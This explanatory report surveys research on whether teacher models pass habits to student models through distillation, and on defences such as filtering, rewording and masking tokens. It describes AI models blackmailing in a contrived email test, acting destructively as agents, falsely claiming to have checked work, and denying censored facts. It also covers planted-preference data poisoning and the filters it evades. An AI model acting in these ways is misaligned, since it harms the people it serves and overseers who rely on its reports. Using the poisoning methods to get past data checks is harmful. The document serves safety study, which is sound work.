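A student does not always end up with its teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong found that a teacher told to love emerald could raise its student's probability of saying "green" more than that of saying "emerald". Across 30 combinations of model, trait category and training data, another trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75 per cent of cases. In 56 per cent, at least one of the traits that gained more was closely related to the teacher's. The same broad groups of traits appeared in five model families, though every student shared its teacher's base model. Testing a descendant only for its ancestor's known flaw could therefore miss a related one.

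Amjith and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL students, which handle both text and images, on 100,000 number sequences. The students' internal representations of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher's favourite thing in 53 of 56 cases, although the training included no pictures. The researchers also used the students to interpret requests for Qwen-Image, a program that generates pictures. Asked for "My favorite cute creature", the program drew a cat about 9 percentage points more often with a student whose teacher favoured cats than with the original model. The colours, patterns and art styles of the generated pictures barely changed.

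The same team also trained students of teachers that hated the animal or colour. Students of a cat-hating teacher named the cat as an animal they loved in 39 per cent of answers, close to the 42 per cent for students of a cat-loving teacher and well above the original model's 8 per cent. Attitude did seem to matter for crimson. Students of the crimson-loving teacher named it as their favourite 65 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for students of the crimson-hating teacher. If some traits pass mainly as a topic, it is hard to say what would pass from a model with a habit that has no topic, such as making false claims about checking.

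### How often ordinary training meets the conditions

Many people who build on open models meet some of the conditions, because they use low-rank adapters with adaptive optimisers and keep the default system prompt. The students of van der Weijden and colleagues, for instance, had rank-8 adapters and trained for three passes with AdamW, a widely used adaptive optimiser. The team kept these settings the same for all three models, so the differences in transfer did not come from the training recipe. A student and its teacher can also easily share a base by chance, as in the start-up's case.

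Other conditions for the effect are much less common in practice. Few developers train on thousands of number sequences from a single teacher, or keep only the replies most typical of that teacher. Companies that distil a large model into a smaller one usually start the student from different weights, and if they train all the weights, the effect would take far more data to appear. Dubiński and colleagues say that real distillation sets are larger and more varied than theirs. They think this could strengthen transfer, but they did not test it.

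Transfer is a realistic possibility for a simple, steerable trait passed between closely related models through an adapter. It is very unlikely between unrelated models when the data contain no trace of the trait. For complicated traits, Dubiński and colleagues have shown only that transfer can happen. In all of these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher its trait with a prompt, a steering vector or targeted fine-tuning. The only fine-tuned teacher that Blank and colleagues tried passed on its preference much less strongly than a prompted one, so flaws that arose unintentionally may not pass as readily as a prompted preference for owls.

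## Do naturally occurring flaws pass through ordinary distillation?

B's habit of claiming to have checked things arose by itself during reinforcement learning, and the start-up trains S on F's ordinary replies, not on lists of numbers as in the owl experiment. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 are closer to this situation. They start with habits that a teacher acquired during its normal development, and most train the student on the teacher's answers to everyday requests. Some of the habits pass to the student, even between unrelated model families and even after researchers delete the answers that display them. In other experiments nothing passes, and the reasons for the difference are only partly clear.

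### Where Gemini's habits come from

Google DeepMind has published some of the most direct evidence, from a study of its own Gemini models. Its interpretability team wanted to know which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-related habits. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash supervised fine-tuning on Google's usual mixture of examples, skipped later stages such as reinforcement learning, and compared these models with the released versions. The tests included harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, a programming task in which the model could cheat, and 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

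The two sets of models scored similarly, so most of these habits seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together. The team had not expected this result and warns that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

A teacher model often writes the example replies for supervised fine-tuning, which makes this stage a form of distillation. A laboratory that has one model write the examples for the next may pass on the first model's habits along with its skills, including habits that arose during reinforcement learning.

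In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind's team studied three "hereditary traits" that Gemini shows after supervised fine-tuning, none of which the researchers had planted. They measured negative emotion by having a test program repeatedly tell the model that it was wrong, while a second model rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. They measured date confusion by having the model summarise documents from 2026, while the second model counted how often it questioned whether the year was 2026. The third trait was blackmail, which they tested in a contrived scenario where the model handles a company's email, learns of an affair and could use it as leverage.

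### The same questions, different teachers

Google DeepMind's team found that deleting the training examples that show a habit and training again is often surprisingly ineffective at removing it. To find out why, the team compared Gemini's fine-tuning with that of OLMo 3, which does not show the three traits. The team suspects that OLMo avoids blackmail only because of its limited capability, since the model hardly ever detects the opportunity.

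The team drew 10,000 prompts at random from OLMo's fine-tuning data and collected four sets of answers to them. One set was OLMo's original training answers, which came from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other sets. Each student started as the pretrained-only version of Gemini 3 Flash. Because the starting model and prompts were the same, any difference between two trained students must come from the answers or from chance.

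Students that learned from Gemini's answers doubted the date and resorted to blackmail much more than students that learned from any of the other three sets. How much a pretrained-only Gemini develops these habits therefore depends on what it trains on. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed from Google's own mixture to OLMo's, but it hardly depended on which model had written the answers.

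The team also mixed Gemini's answers with OLMo's at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the data. Blackmail appeared at a smaller share, though its measurements were noisier.

### Deleting answers and replacing them

The random mixtures show that the amount of Gemini data matters, but they don't show which answers carry a habit. The team therefore picked out groups of prompts that might matter. One group was the 734 prompts, out of 10,000, where Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date, and another was the 540 where one of the answers involved playing a role. For most groups, the team trained four students, two on Gemini's answers to every prompt outside the group and two on OLMo's. Inside the group, the team either switched to the other model's answers or deleted the prompts.

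Whether the student doubted the date depended on which model had answered the date prompts. It doubted the date if Gemini had answered those prompts and OLMo all the others, but not if the two were swapped. The role-playing prompts controlled blackmail in the same way. But deleting either group of prompts had almost no effect. A student trained on Gemini's answers to everything except the date prompts still doubted the date.

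A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a student's log-odds of doubting the date are g + d, where g is a general tendency shaped by all of the training answers and d changes only with answers to date prompts. Suppose also that d starts at 2, because pretraining text contains little written in 2026. Gemini's ordinary answers bring g to 1, and OLMo's bring it to −5. If the date prompts stay in the data, training adjusts d until the total matches the log-odds of the model that answered them, which are 3 for Gemini and −3 for OLMo.

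| Answers to date prompts | Answers to other prompts | g | d | g + d | Rate of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | −5 | 8 | 3 | 95% |
| None (deleted) | OLMo's | −5 | 2 | −3 | 5% |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | 1 | −4 | −3 | 5% |
| None (deleted) | Gemini's | 1 | 2 | 3 | 95% |

The numbers are made up, but they follow the pattern the team found. Deletion leaves the student to infer how to answer date prompts from pretraining and from Gemini's other answers, which point towards the same habit, whereas replacement shows it what to do instead.

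Replacing answers is also a stronger intervention than deleting them, as the team acknowledges, because it gives the student new examples to learn from. Its success therefore does not prove that the original answers to those prompts caused the habit. The reverse run is better evidence because Gemini's answers to about 5 or 7 per cent of the prompts were enough to produce the habit when all the other answers came from OLMo's data.

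Other groups of prompts had little effect on date confusion beyond what their size would predict, but nearly all of them affected blackmail. One group consisted of 89 safety-related prompts that Gemini or OLMo had refused to answer. Using Gemini's answers for only these prompts, less than 1 per cent of the data, raised the blackmail rate. The team thinks Gemini often blackmails because it readily plays roles, so a student that learns to play roles also learns to blackmail.

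For the start-up, deleting every answer in which F claims to have checked something might therefore achieve little. F's other answers might be just as overconfident, and S could generalise from them. Having a more careful model answer the same questions would probably work better, but the start-up would need to know which questions matter. That can be hard to guess, since few people would have expected blackmail to depend on role-playing.

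### Seven possible explanations

Google DeepMind's team listed seven reasons why deleting examples might fail, and its experiments bear on most of them.

| Explanation | How the habit would reach the student | Fit with the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | Answers with a faint form of the habit get past the filter, and the student generalises from them | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | The answers carry a signal that has nothing to do with their content | Unlikely |
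| A character from pretraining | Fine-tuning teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts what it has read about Gemini | Unlikely in its simple form |
| A character from fine-tuning | The remaining answers suggest an assistant that would also have the habit | Still possible |
| Missing guidance | The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible for negative emotion only |
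| Unfortunate prompts | The choice of prompts distorts the student, whichever model answers them | Possible for negative emotion only |
| A habit fixed in pretraining | Any fine-tuning data would bring out the habit | Poor for date confusion and blackmail |

The team gives two reasons for doubting that subliminal learning was the cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, and subliminal learning usually requires the same initial weights. Students also doubted the date less often than their teachers but blackmailed more often, a mismatch the team would not expect if students simply absorbed their teachers' traits.

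The first reason is weaker than it looks, because transfer may not require identical weights if the models behave very much alike. Two Gemini models may well have been pretrained on much of the same text, and could be closer to each other than models from different companies. The date results also support the team's view, though. The habit depended mostly on prompts where dates came up, so much of the signal lay in the subject matter of the answers.

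If the simple form of the pretraining-character explanation were right, all three habits would rise and fall together. They did not, so one general sense of "being Gemini" probably does not control them.

Two explanations remain for date confusion and blackmail, and they are hard to separate. In one, the student learns to be more sceptical from many slightly sceptical answers. In the other, it infers from the answers as a whole what sort of assistant it is supposed to be, and that assistant happens to doubt dates. Date confusion rises smoothly with Gemini's share of the data, which the team considers mild but inconclusive evidence for the second explanation.

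A single laboratory did all of this work and controlled both teacher and student. It knew which model had written each answer, could regenerate the answers with another teacher, and could restart from the pretrained-only version of Gemini 3 Flash, which outsiders do not have. A start-up that builds on someone else's model usually has none of these advantages. No one outside Google can repeat the experiment on Gemini itself, and the team presents its results as preliminary.

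### The same effect in open models

An independent researcher has since tried the experiment on models that anyone can download. The code and trained models are public, and one run cost about $30 for training and $3 for the teacher's answers. The teacher answered 20,000 prompts from the mixture used for OLMo, and the student trained for one pass over the answers with a LoRA adapter and a high learning rate. The teacher and student always came from different families, so subliminal learning probably doesn't explain anything that passed between them.

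Google's Gemma 3 often responds to repeated criticism with despair. A pretrained-only Qwen3.5 with 9 billion weights learned a weaker form of this from Gemma's answers. The researcher had a judge model delete every answer with any trace of negative emotion, 1,011 in all, but the student still averaged 0.68 on the scale from 0 to 10, higher than a comparison student that had learned from a Llama model. A stricter filter that pooled several judgements deleted almost twice as many answers but lowered the average only to 0.63, a drop within the variation between training runs. Most of the student's emotional replies scored 1 or 2, so it was far less distressed than its teacher.

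The student might have been negative because it had learned to identify as Gemma and its training text described Google's models as gloomy. To test this, the researcher deleted all answers containing words such as "Google" or "Gemma". A student trained on the remaining answers no longer called itself Gemma but was just as negative. This result is evidence against the idea that the student adopts a character described in its training text, at least for negativity.

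In the blackmail experiment, the teacher was Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights, which chose blackmail almost every time in a version of the email test where its goals conflicted with the company's. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a chat-trained model from Nvidia with 120 billion weights. Before training, it blackmailed in 7 of 150 runs (about 5 per cent). After training on Gemma's answers, three separately trained copies blackmailed in 116 of 450 runs (about 26 per cent), with individual rates from 21 to 31 per cent. Almost all of the increase came in runs where the test gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's.

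Role-playing mattered here as well. Deleting the 844 prompts that involved it left the blackmail rate at 26 per cent, while replacing Gemma's answers to them with those of a chat-trained Qwen3.5 cut the rate to 8.7 per cent. That is still above Qwen's own 2 per cent, so other answers must have passed on some of the habit. The result fairly closely repeats Google DeepMind's finding, with a teacher and student from different companies.

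Blackmail did not pass to every student. When the pretrained-only Qwen3.5 learned from Gemma 4's answers, it blackmailed in at most 1 per cent of runs. A Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights reached at most 3 per cent, about the same as before training. Llama was probably too small for the test, since about half of its replies in one version turned into gibberish. Qwen's low rate is harder to explain, because its replies did address the scenario. They dismissed the emails about the affair as private and did nothing more with them.

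Date confusion is missing from the replication. None of the open candidate teachers showed it, but several newer Gemini models didn't show it on the same short test either, so the test may have been too weak to detect it.

### A censoring teacher

Political censorship is a somewhat different kind of flaw from B's false claims, because the developers of Chinese models may well have intended it. But it poses much the same risk to someone who distils such a model without wanting its politics. The replication used the chat-trained Qwen3.5 with 9 billion weights as its teacher. When asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or the treatment of the Uyghurs, this model refuses to answer or repeats official claims. Across 90 questions with documented answers, it actively denied about 44 per cent of the facts.

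The student was the small Llama 3.2 base model, which denied about 1 per cent of the same facts before distillation. A classifier checked the 20,000 training answers for politically sensitive content about China and removed the only four it found. After training on the rest, the student denied about 35 per cent of the facts. Early follow-up work suggests that more general political material, which a filter for Chinese topics would leave in, may have passed on the tendency to deny them.

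The researcher then wrote 660 questions about China and added them to the training data. When Qwen supplied the answers, the student's rate of denial rose to 48 per cent, slightly above the teacher's. When Gemma 3 supplied honest answers, the rate fell to about 5 per cent, near that of models that had no censoring teacher. The honest answers made up only about 3 per cent of the data, but they outweighed whatever the other 20,000 had taught the student about this subject.

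### Where censorship did not pass

CTGT, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models and sells distilled ones, published the opposite result in July 2026. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the study on the forum Hacker News in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. The study distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has 120 billion weights, to teach it financial reasoning.

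CTGT measured censorship with 152 pairs of questions. One question in each pair concerned a Chinese subject, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward, and the other a comparable subject elsewhere, such as the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine. Four judge models scored each answer from 0 to 100. Unlike a simple count of refusals, the score difference within each pair separates censorship of Chinese subjects from a general reluctance to discuss terrible events.

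On the central set of political questions, DeepSeek's answers were 45 points worse for the Chinese subjects than for their counterparts. According to cgorlla, the gap in the students stayed within 1 point of the gap in the original GPT-OSS. A table in Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a vendor's article about the study, lists slightly different gaps of +0.43 for the original model and −1.39 for the DeepSeek-taught student. That would be a change of almost 2 points, but in the opposite direction from DeepSeek's gap and much smaller than it.

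In an example Semafor reported, DeepSeek responded to a question about detention camps for Uyghurs by claiming that there was no evidence for them, while the student responded that the evidence showed people held in "internment-type facilities". Semafor also pointed out that the study covers a single pair of models and does not explain why the censorship did not pass to the student. CTGT has a commercial interest in the question because doubts about Chinese models affect its market, although it told Semafor that it does not use them in the models it sells.

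DeepSeek's part in the training was very small. When GPT-OSS made a mistake in a finance problem, DeepSeek supplied a short hint at the point where the reasoning went wrong. GPT-OSS continued from there in its own words, and training covered only about the next 100 tokens. According to Penligent, there were 176 such examples and 181 complete solutions, none of which touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. At 100 tokens each, the 176 examples come to about 18,000 tokens, compared with about 18 million tokens of Gemma 3's answers in the open replication.

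Several Hacker News readers objected that the result was obvious, since nobody would expect finance lessons to carry political views. Gorlla replied that he had expected it too, but that most companies distil models for narrow tasks like this one and the public debate needs measurements. That reasonably defends a modest conclusion, but his post's title claims more than a study of finance hints can support.

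### DeepSeek's own distilled models

The students that DeepSeek made from R1 are a larger test. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors, after removing any that one of three other models treated as harmful, to isolate censorship specific to R1. R1 gave a stock answer praising China's position to 97 per cent of the prompts and refused the rest outright.

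The six distilled models, four based on Qwen and two on Llama, censored between 0.15 and 0.30 per cent of these prompts. Their training set was about forty times the size of the one in the open replication. In one censored answer, the student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 and then declined to discuss Tiananmen Square. Naseh and colleagues think the training data may have included a few censored answers.

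The researchers deliberately mixed different numbers of censored answers about Taiwan into 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a chat-trained Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on them. With ten censored answers, the model censored 82 per cent of new questions about Taiwan, and with thirty it censored 191 out of 200. Its scores on mathematics and science changed little, but the censorship spread to other sensitive Chinese subjects. Since a few direct examples were enough, the near absence of censorship in DeepSeek's students suggests that their training data contained hardly any.

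### Why the results differ

The table compares the cases. All the students that started from pretrained-only models had to learn from the teacher how to be an assistant.

| Teacher and student | Student before distillation | Training data | Did the trait pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash | Pretrained only | 10,000 varied prompts | Date confusion and blackmail did |
| Gemma 3 to Qwen3.5 (9 billion weights) | Pretrained only | 20,000 varied prompts | Negative emotion did, in a milder form |
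| Gemma 4 to Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | Pretrained only | 20,000 varied prompts | Blackmail did not |
| Gemma 4 to Nemotron 3 (120 billion) | Chat-trained | 20,000 varied prompts | Blackmail rose from 5% to 26% |
| Qwen3.5 to Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Pretrained only | 20,000 varied prompts | False denials rose from 1% to 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash to GPT-OSS (120 billion) | Chat-trained | A few hundred finance examples | Censorship did not |
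| DeepSeek R1 to six Qwen and Llama models | Mixed | About 800,000 samples | Censorship hardly did (0.15–0.30%) |

The narrow range of CTGT's training data is the most plausible explanation for its null result. Varied prompts draw out a teacher's manner on many subjects, including how it handles disagreement, authority and uncertainty, and a student can generalise from that to questions about Tiananmen Square. Corrections to bond price calculations reveal little of this manner. But CTGT's study also differed from the replication in the amount of data and the kind of student, so the null result can't be attributed to breadth alone. Repeating CTGT's test with 20,000 varied prompts, or training the small Llama on Qwen's finance answers alone, would separate these factors, but none of these studies did either.

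Chat training does not fully protect a student from picking up a teacher's habits. In the blackmail results, the chat-trained Nemotron picked up the habit, while the pretrained-only Qwen did not. Chat training may still help when there are few examples, since the student already has settled ways of answering. GPT-OSS already answered questions about China openly, and a few hundred examples from another subject did not change that.

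The tests also differ, so one could miss a habit that the other catches. Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock answers, while the open replication counted how many individual facts the student denied. A student that writes its own fluent paragraph but leaves out or disputes one central fact would probably count as uncensored in the first test and as dishonest in the second. Nobody has run the fact-by-fact test on DeepSeek's students.

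Reasoning may also explain part of the gap. When R1 censors a question, it usually skips its reasoning and goes straight to a stock answer. Naseh and colleagues got full answers to 98 per cent of the prompts by starting the reasoning for it. DeepSeek trained its students to reason before answering, so they may have learned R1's more open behaviour and little of its censorship. In the replication's censorship experiment, neither teacher nor student reasoned before answering. No one has yet compared distillation with and without reasoning using the same teacher and student.

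The student's size matters most for habits that require skill. The 3-billion-parameter Llama readily learned to deny facts, which takes one sentence, but could not follow the email scenario well enough to blackmail anyone. A null result from a small student is weak evidence that the teacher's data are clean, because the same data might pass the habit to a larger student that can act on it.

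## Can cleaning the data or retraining the student stop a teacher's disposition from passing on?

The start-up that trains S on F's answers can try to keep F's habits out of S by deleting suspicious answers, having another model reword them, mixing in answers from elsewhere, or training S further after distillation. Researchers test these methods by planting a disposition in one copy of a teacher and comparing it with a copy that lacks it. Such experiments are better for comparing the methods than for predicting how much of B's habit, which nobody planted, would reach S.

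### One teacher, two dispositions

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of the chat-trained Qwen3-32B to be cautious and another to be reckless. They used 22 unfinished statements about decisions at work, each with a cautious and a reckless ending, and trained each copy to prefer the matching endings. In one statement, about a change that carries a two per cent chance of injury, the cautious ending holds the change back until the risk is gone, and the reckless one treats two per cent as low enough to go ahead. During training, they also pushed each copy's internal activations towards the ending it was being trained to reject, so that it had to learn the preference firmly.

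A control copy learned preferences unrelated to safety, such as giving distances in metres. The researchers had good reason to include this control, because in a pilot with a different type of statement, a similar one reproduced 68 per cent of a shift in behaviour that they might otherwise have attributed to the content of the training.

The measure was ManagerBench, a test in which a model runs some operation and must choose between its goal and people's safety. In one scenario, a model managing delivery vans can halve delivery times by accepting a 5 per cent chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the share of such scenarios in which the model takes the safer option. It was 51 per cent for the original Qwen3-32B, 25 per cent for the harm-accepting version and 56 per cent for the harm-avoiding one. The versions did not differ significantly in scientific knowledge, following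 instructions or refusing harmful requests, so a developer who checked only those things would have accepted both as teachers.

All the versions then answered 16,364 questions, mostly on science and technology, with step-by-step reasoning. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that every version answered correctly at least once. For each question, they took one correct answer from each of three teachers: the original, the harm-accepting version and the harm-avoiding version. The three sets of training data therefore covered the same questions and contained only correct answers, with no harmful requests or refusals.

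The students were three chat-trained models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Each was trained with a LoRA adapter on one set of answers at a time. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with a second teacher, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

### How far the students moved

The table gives harm avoidance in per cent, before distillation and after training on each teacher's answers.

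| Teacher | Student | Before distillation | After original teacher | After harm-accepting teacher | After harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 46 | 31 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14 | 25 | 19 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24 | 45 | 28 | 52 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 27 | 31 | 44 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Ministral-8B | 14 | 11 | 10 | 16 |
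| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24 | 31 | 30 | 31 |

With the Qwen teachers, all three student models moved toward whichever teacher they were trained on. The gap between the harm-avoiding teacher's student and the harm-accepting teacher's student was 28 points for Qwen2.5, 15 for Ministral and 24 for Granite, compared with 31 points between the teachers themselves. When the researchers retrained the Qwen2.5 and Granite students twice more with different random seeds, the gap varied between 17 and 28 points. Ministral and Granite were made by different companies from the teacher and do not share its starting weights, so ordinary subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation.

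A developer could easily overlook this effect. Ministral and Granite were both more careful after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than before, because Qwen3-32B's answers raised harm avoidance in general and the planted disposition reversed only part of the gain. Someone who tested Granite only before and after distillation would have seen an improvement from 24 to 28 per cent and been satisfied. They would have needed to train a second student on the original teacher's answers to the same questions to learn that Granite would have reached 45 per cent without the planted disposition.

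The Mistral teachers influenced their students much less than the Qwen teachers did. The gap between their students was 14 points for Qwen2.5, 6 for Ministral and less than 1 for Granite. The two Mistral teachers differed from each other by 27 points, nearly as much as the Qwen teachers did, so a weaker planted disposition can't be the main reason. Ministral comes from the same company as the teachers but moved less than Qwen2.5, so sharing a developer did not strengthen the effect. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause, and two teacher families are too few to show which result is typical.

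The shift was also fairly specific. Two tests of compliance with harmful requests showed no consistent order among the students. In a test where agents can turn to a forbidden tool when the permitted one keeps failing, students of the harm-accepting Qwen teacher chose the forbidden tool more often than students of the harm-avoiding one. That comparison is shaky because one Qwen2.5 student called any tool in 37 per cent of the scenarios and the other in 17 per cent, and the Granite result depends on how one scores unfinished scenarios.

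### When the teacher writes nothing

Most countermeasures work on text the teacher generates, but on-policy distillation doesn't use any. The student answers each question itself, and the teacher only supplies the probability it would have given each token. Training then makes the student more likely to choose tokens that have a higher probability under the teacher than under the student, for example 0.4 rather than 0.2.

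Tang and Yen tried this with Qwen2.5 and Granite and the three Qwen3-32B teachers. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5's harm avoidance was 28 per cent when the harm-accepting teacher scored and 36 per cent when the harm-avoiding one did, and Granite's was 33 and 43 per cent. These gaps are smaller than with written answers, but the learning rate was a tenth as high and they did not tune the method, so the comparison doesn't show that scoring is safer. Granite also lost some accuracy on science questions in all nine runs. Distilling this way leaves no teacher-written answers to filter, reword or mask.

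### Deleting what looks dangerous

Keyword filtering is the easiest defence, and it has been tested on AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as file commands. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) created a teacher by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response, until it deleted things readily. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or producing a report. The researchers discarded every plan that matched one of 25 word patterns for destruction or named a destructive tool, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest.

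The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual login activity, which it could delete, suspend or flag for review. Its first real action was destructive in 35.5 per cent of trials, against 1.2 per cent for the original model. Part of the increase came from the student copying another habit the teacher had learned in training, writing very short plans with a single immediate action. When a control teacher learned the same tasks in the same format but with reversible actions, its student's first real action was still destructive in 6.9 per cent of trials.

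The researchers therefore built a second test, in which the tools ran and the agent could look things up before acting. The student acted destructively first in 24.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 4.9 per cent for the control student. A file, account or record was irreversibly lost in a third of the student's episodes, compared with 6 per cent for the original model and 11 per cent for the control student. The student obeyed explicit prohibitions in nearly every case, so the habit appeared mainly where the instructions left the choice open.

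Individual students varied widely around the averages. Three training runs with identical settings produced students that chose destruction in 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent of the single-step trials. A developer who trained only the second student might conclude that the filter had nearly worked.

Dang and colleagues added a language model as a second auditor. In a small trial, it caught all five destructive plans that contained no forbidden word. Among 1,200 plans that had already passed the keyword filter, it found one more to remove. Students trained on the remaining plans averaged 41.8 per cent, which is no improvement. The filter might itself leave a trace of the teacher's bias in the data. It removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the set of tasks that survived depended on the teacher's bias. An auditor who reads plans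 one at a time would not notice this gap. This explanation remains a conjecture, and it can't fully account for the result, because larger teachers kept most of their plans and their students still picked up the habit.

The researchers trained another teacher to destroy things only when a certain phrase appeared, but its students did not pick up this behaviour. However, the teacher had learned the rule weakly, acting destructively in only 18 to 64 per cent of the cases with the phrase, so the result is limited evidence about backdoors in general.

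Restricting the data to harmless requests does not suffice either when teacher and student share a base. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a teacher's refusals with a steering vector and collected its answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. They then measured what share of the damage reached the student:

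transfer ratio = (student's rate − control student's rate) ÷ (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

Each rate is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer. At the strongest setting for Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher's rate rose from 4 to 92 per cent. Its student reached 60 per cent and the control student 6 per cent. The student's 54-point excess over the control, divided by the teacher's 88-point rise, gives a ratio of 0.61. For Llama-2-7B the ratio was at most 0.32, and almost nothing passed until the teacher was badly compromised. When the teacher's rate was 45 per cent, its student's was only 5 per cent. A model's own refusals may therefore protect it somewhat, although each ratio comes from a single student.

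Choosing only correct answers is also a filter, and *Imprinting* shows that a disposition can get through it. The experiment doesn't show whether the selection partly reduced the transfer, because Tang and Yen trained no students on unselected answers.

### Eleven defences against a planted sentiment

A filter can fail because it doesn't know what to look for. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this in the experiment on hidden fondness discussed earlier in connection with unrelated models. The targets of that fondness included Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Stalin, as well as the United Kingdom. After removing visible references to the target, the researchers applied further defences to the remaining answers. For some of these defences, they gave the filter full details of the target and the method.

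Students from four model families, two of them OpenAI's, still named the target as their favourite far more often than students trained on clean data, which almost never did. No word filter or language-model judge flagged more than 6 per cent of the tainted answers, about as many as such filters flag in clean data. GPT-4.1 trained on the Catholic-leaning teacher's answers named Catholicism 66 per cent of the time after the best-informed judge had cleaned the data, and 64 per cent of the time when a random tenth of the answers was deleted instead. The same filters caught several older kinds of attack almost perfectly, but they work by flagging suspicious examples, and this data set contained few.

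The reported count of eleven defences is slightly high, as it seems to include random deletion, which served as a control. Five of the others were tested on only one student model. One of those five was a classifier trained on samples of the tainted data, which no real developer would have. It reduced the preference for Stalin to zero but did not eliminate the preferences for the other three targets.

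Critics doubted whether the signal was really hidden. In the comments on *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, the team's first post about the work, a reader suggested calling the effect "subtle generalization" and keeping "subliminal learning" for transfer within one base model. The team had already conceded in the post that the method was not strictly subliminal, because answers to open-ended requests keep associations with the target. Commenters also noticed that the data set from the Stalin-loving teacher was full of phrases about forging ahead. A follow-up, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, reported that such overt examples do not seem to explain the transfer.

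Draganov and colleagues themselves leave room for a milder version of the criticism. They suggest that models may learn common links between turns of phrase and their subjects during pretraining, so that a slight slant in wording has the same associations in models from different companies. For example, the best-informed judge rejected a list of party supplies that mentioned "bin liners". The slant would pass most easily where the teacher has freedom in what to write, and transfer was several times stronger from open-ended requests than from moderately open ones. Others found that people could often guess the target from the filtered text, which also fits this explanation. If it is right, the countermeasure should target the wording of the whole set, since no single answer is at fault.

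### Having another model reword the answers

Rewording the answers can weaken a signal that lies in the choice of words, but not reliably. In *Phantom Transfer*, having GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer helped somewhat more than filtering. GPT-4.1 mini's preference for Reagan fell from 78 to 24 per cent and for Catholicism from 66 to 32, but its preference for the United Kingdom rose from 36 to 52.

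Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models reword the Qwen teachers' answers, then trained all three students on every version. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained more careful than the student of the harm-accepting teacher. The rewording seems to have been light. After Qwen2.5 reworded the answers, more than 90 per cent of the words at divergence tokens were still somewhere in the answer. About 65 per cent of them again marked points where the two teachers would have continued differently, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of randomly chosen words.

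The model that reworded the answers also influenced the student. Ministral was initially the least careful of the three students. When it reworded the answers, Qwen2.5 became 10 to 27 points less harm-avoiding than before distillation, whichever teacher had written the originals, including the harm-avoiding one. A developer who has another model reword a teacher's answers in effect adds a second teacher, and should test that model too. Rewording can also spoil correct solutions, so some answers are lost.

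### Leaving out the divergence tokens

Masking divergence tokens nearly abolished the transfer of simple preferences through number sequences. These tokens made up only about 2 per cent of the text in worked solutions to science questions, and few of them look suspicious. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35 per cent of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the harm-avoiding teacher's. Deleting particular words would therefore not help, because the signal lies in where a word occurs.

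Tang and Yen excluded these positions from the training loss and compared the resulting students with others trained with the same number of random positions excluded. The gap in harm avoidance between the two teachers' students shrank by 64 per cent for Granite, from 26 to 9.5 points, but by only 28 per cent for Qwen2.5, from 27 to 20 points. This is a large effect for so small a deletion, and accuracy on science questions did not change significantly. A real difference remained for both models, so the disposition must also have spread through text where both teachers' first choice was the same.

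Finding the divergence tokens requires a second teacher that differs from the first only in the disposition, and access to both teachers' predictions. The start-up can't use B as the second teacher, because B and F share the habit of claiming to have checked things. It would need to repeat F's fine-tuning on the corrected model B2, and it could then use the resulting model as the teacher instead.

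### Diluting the data

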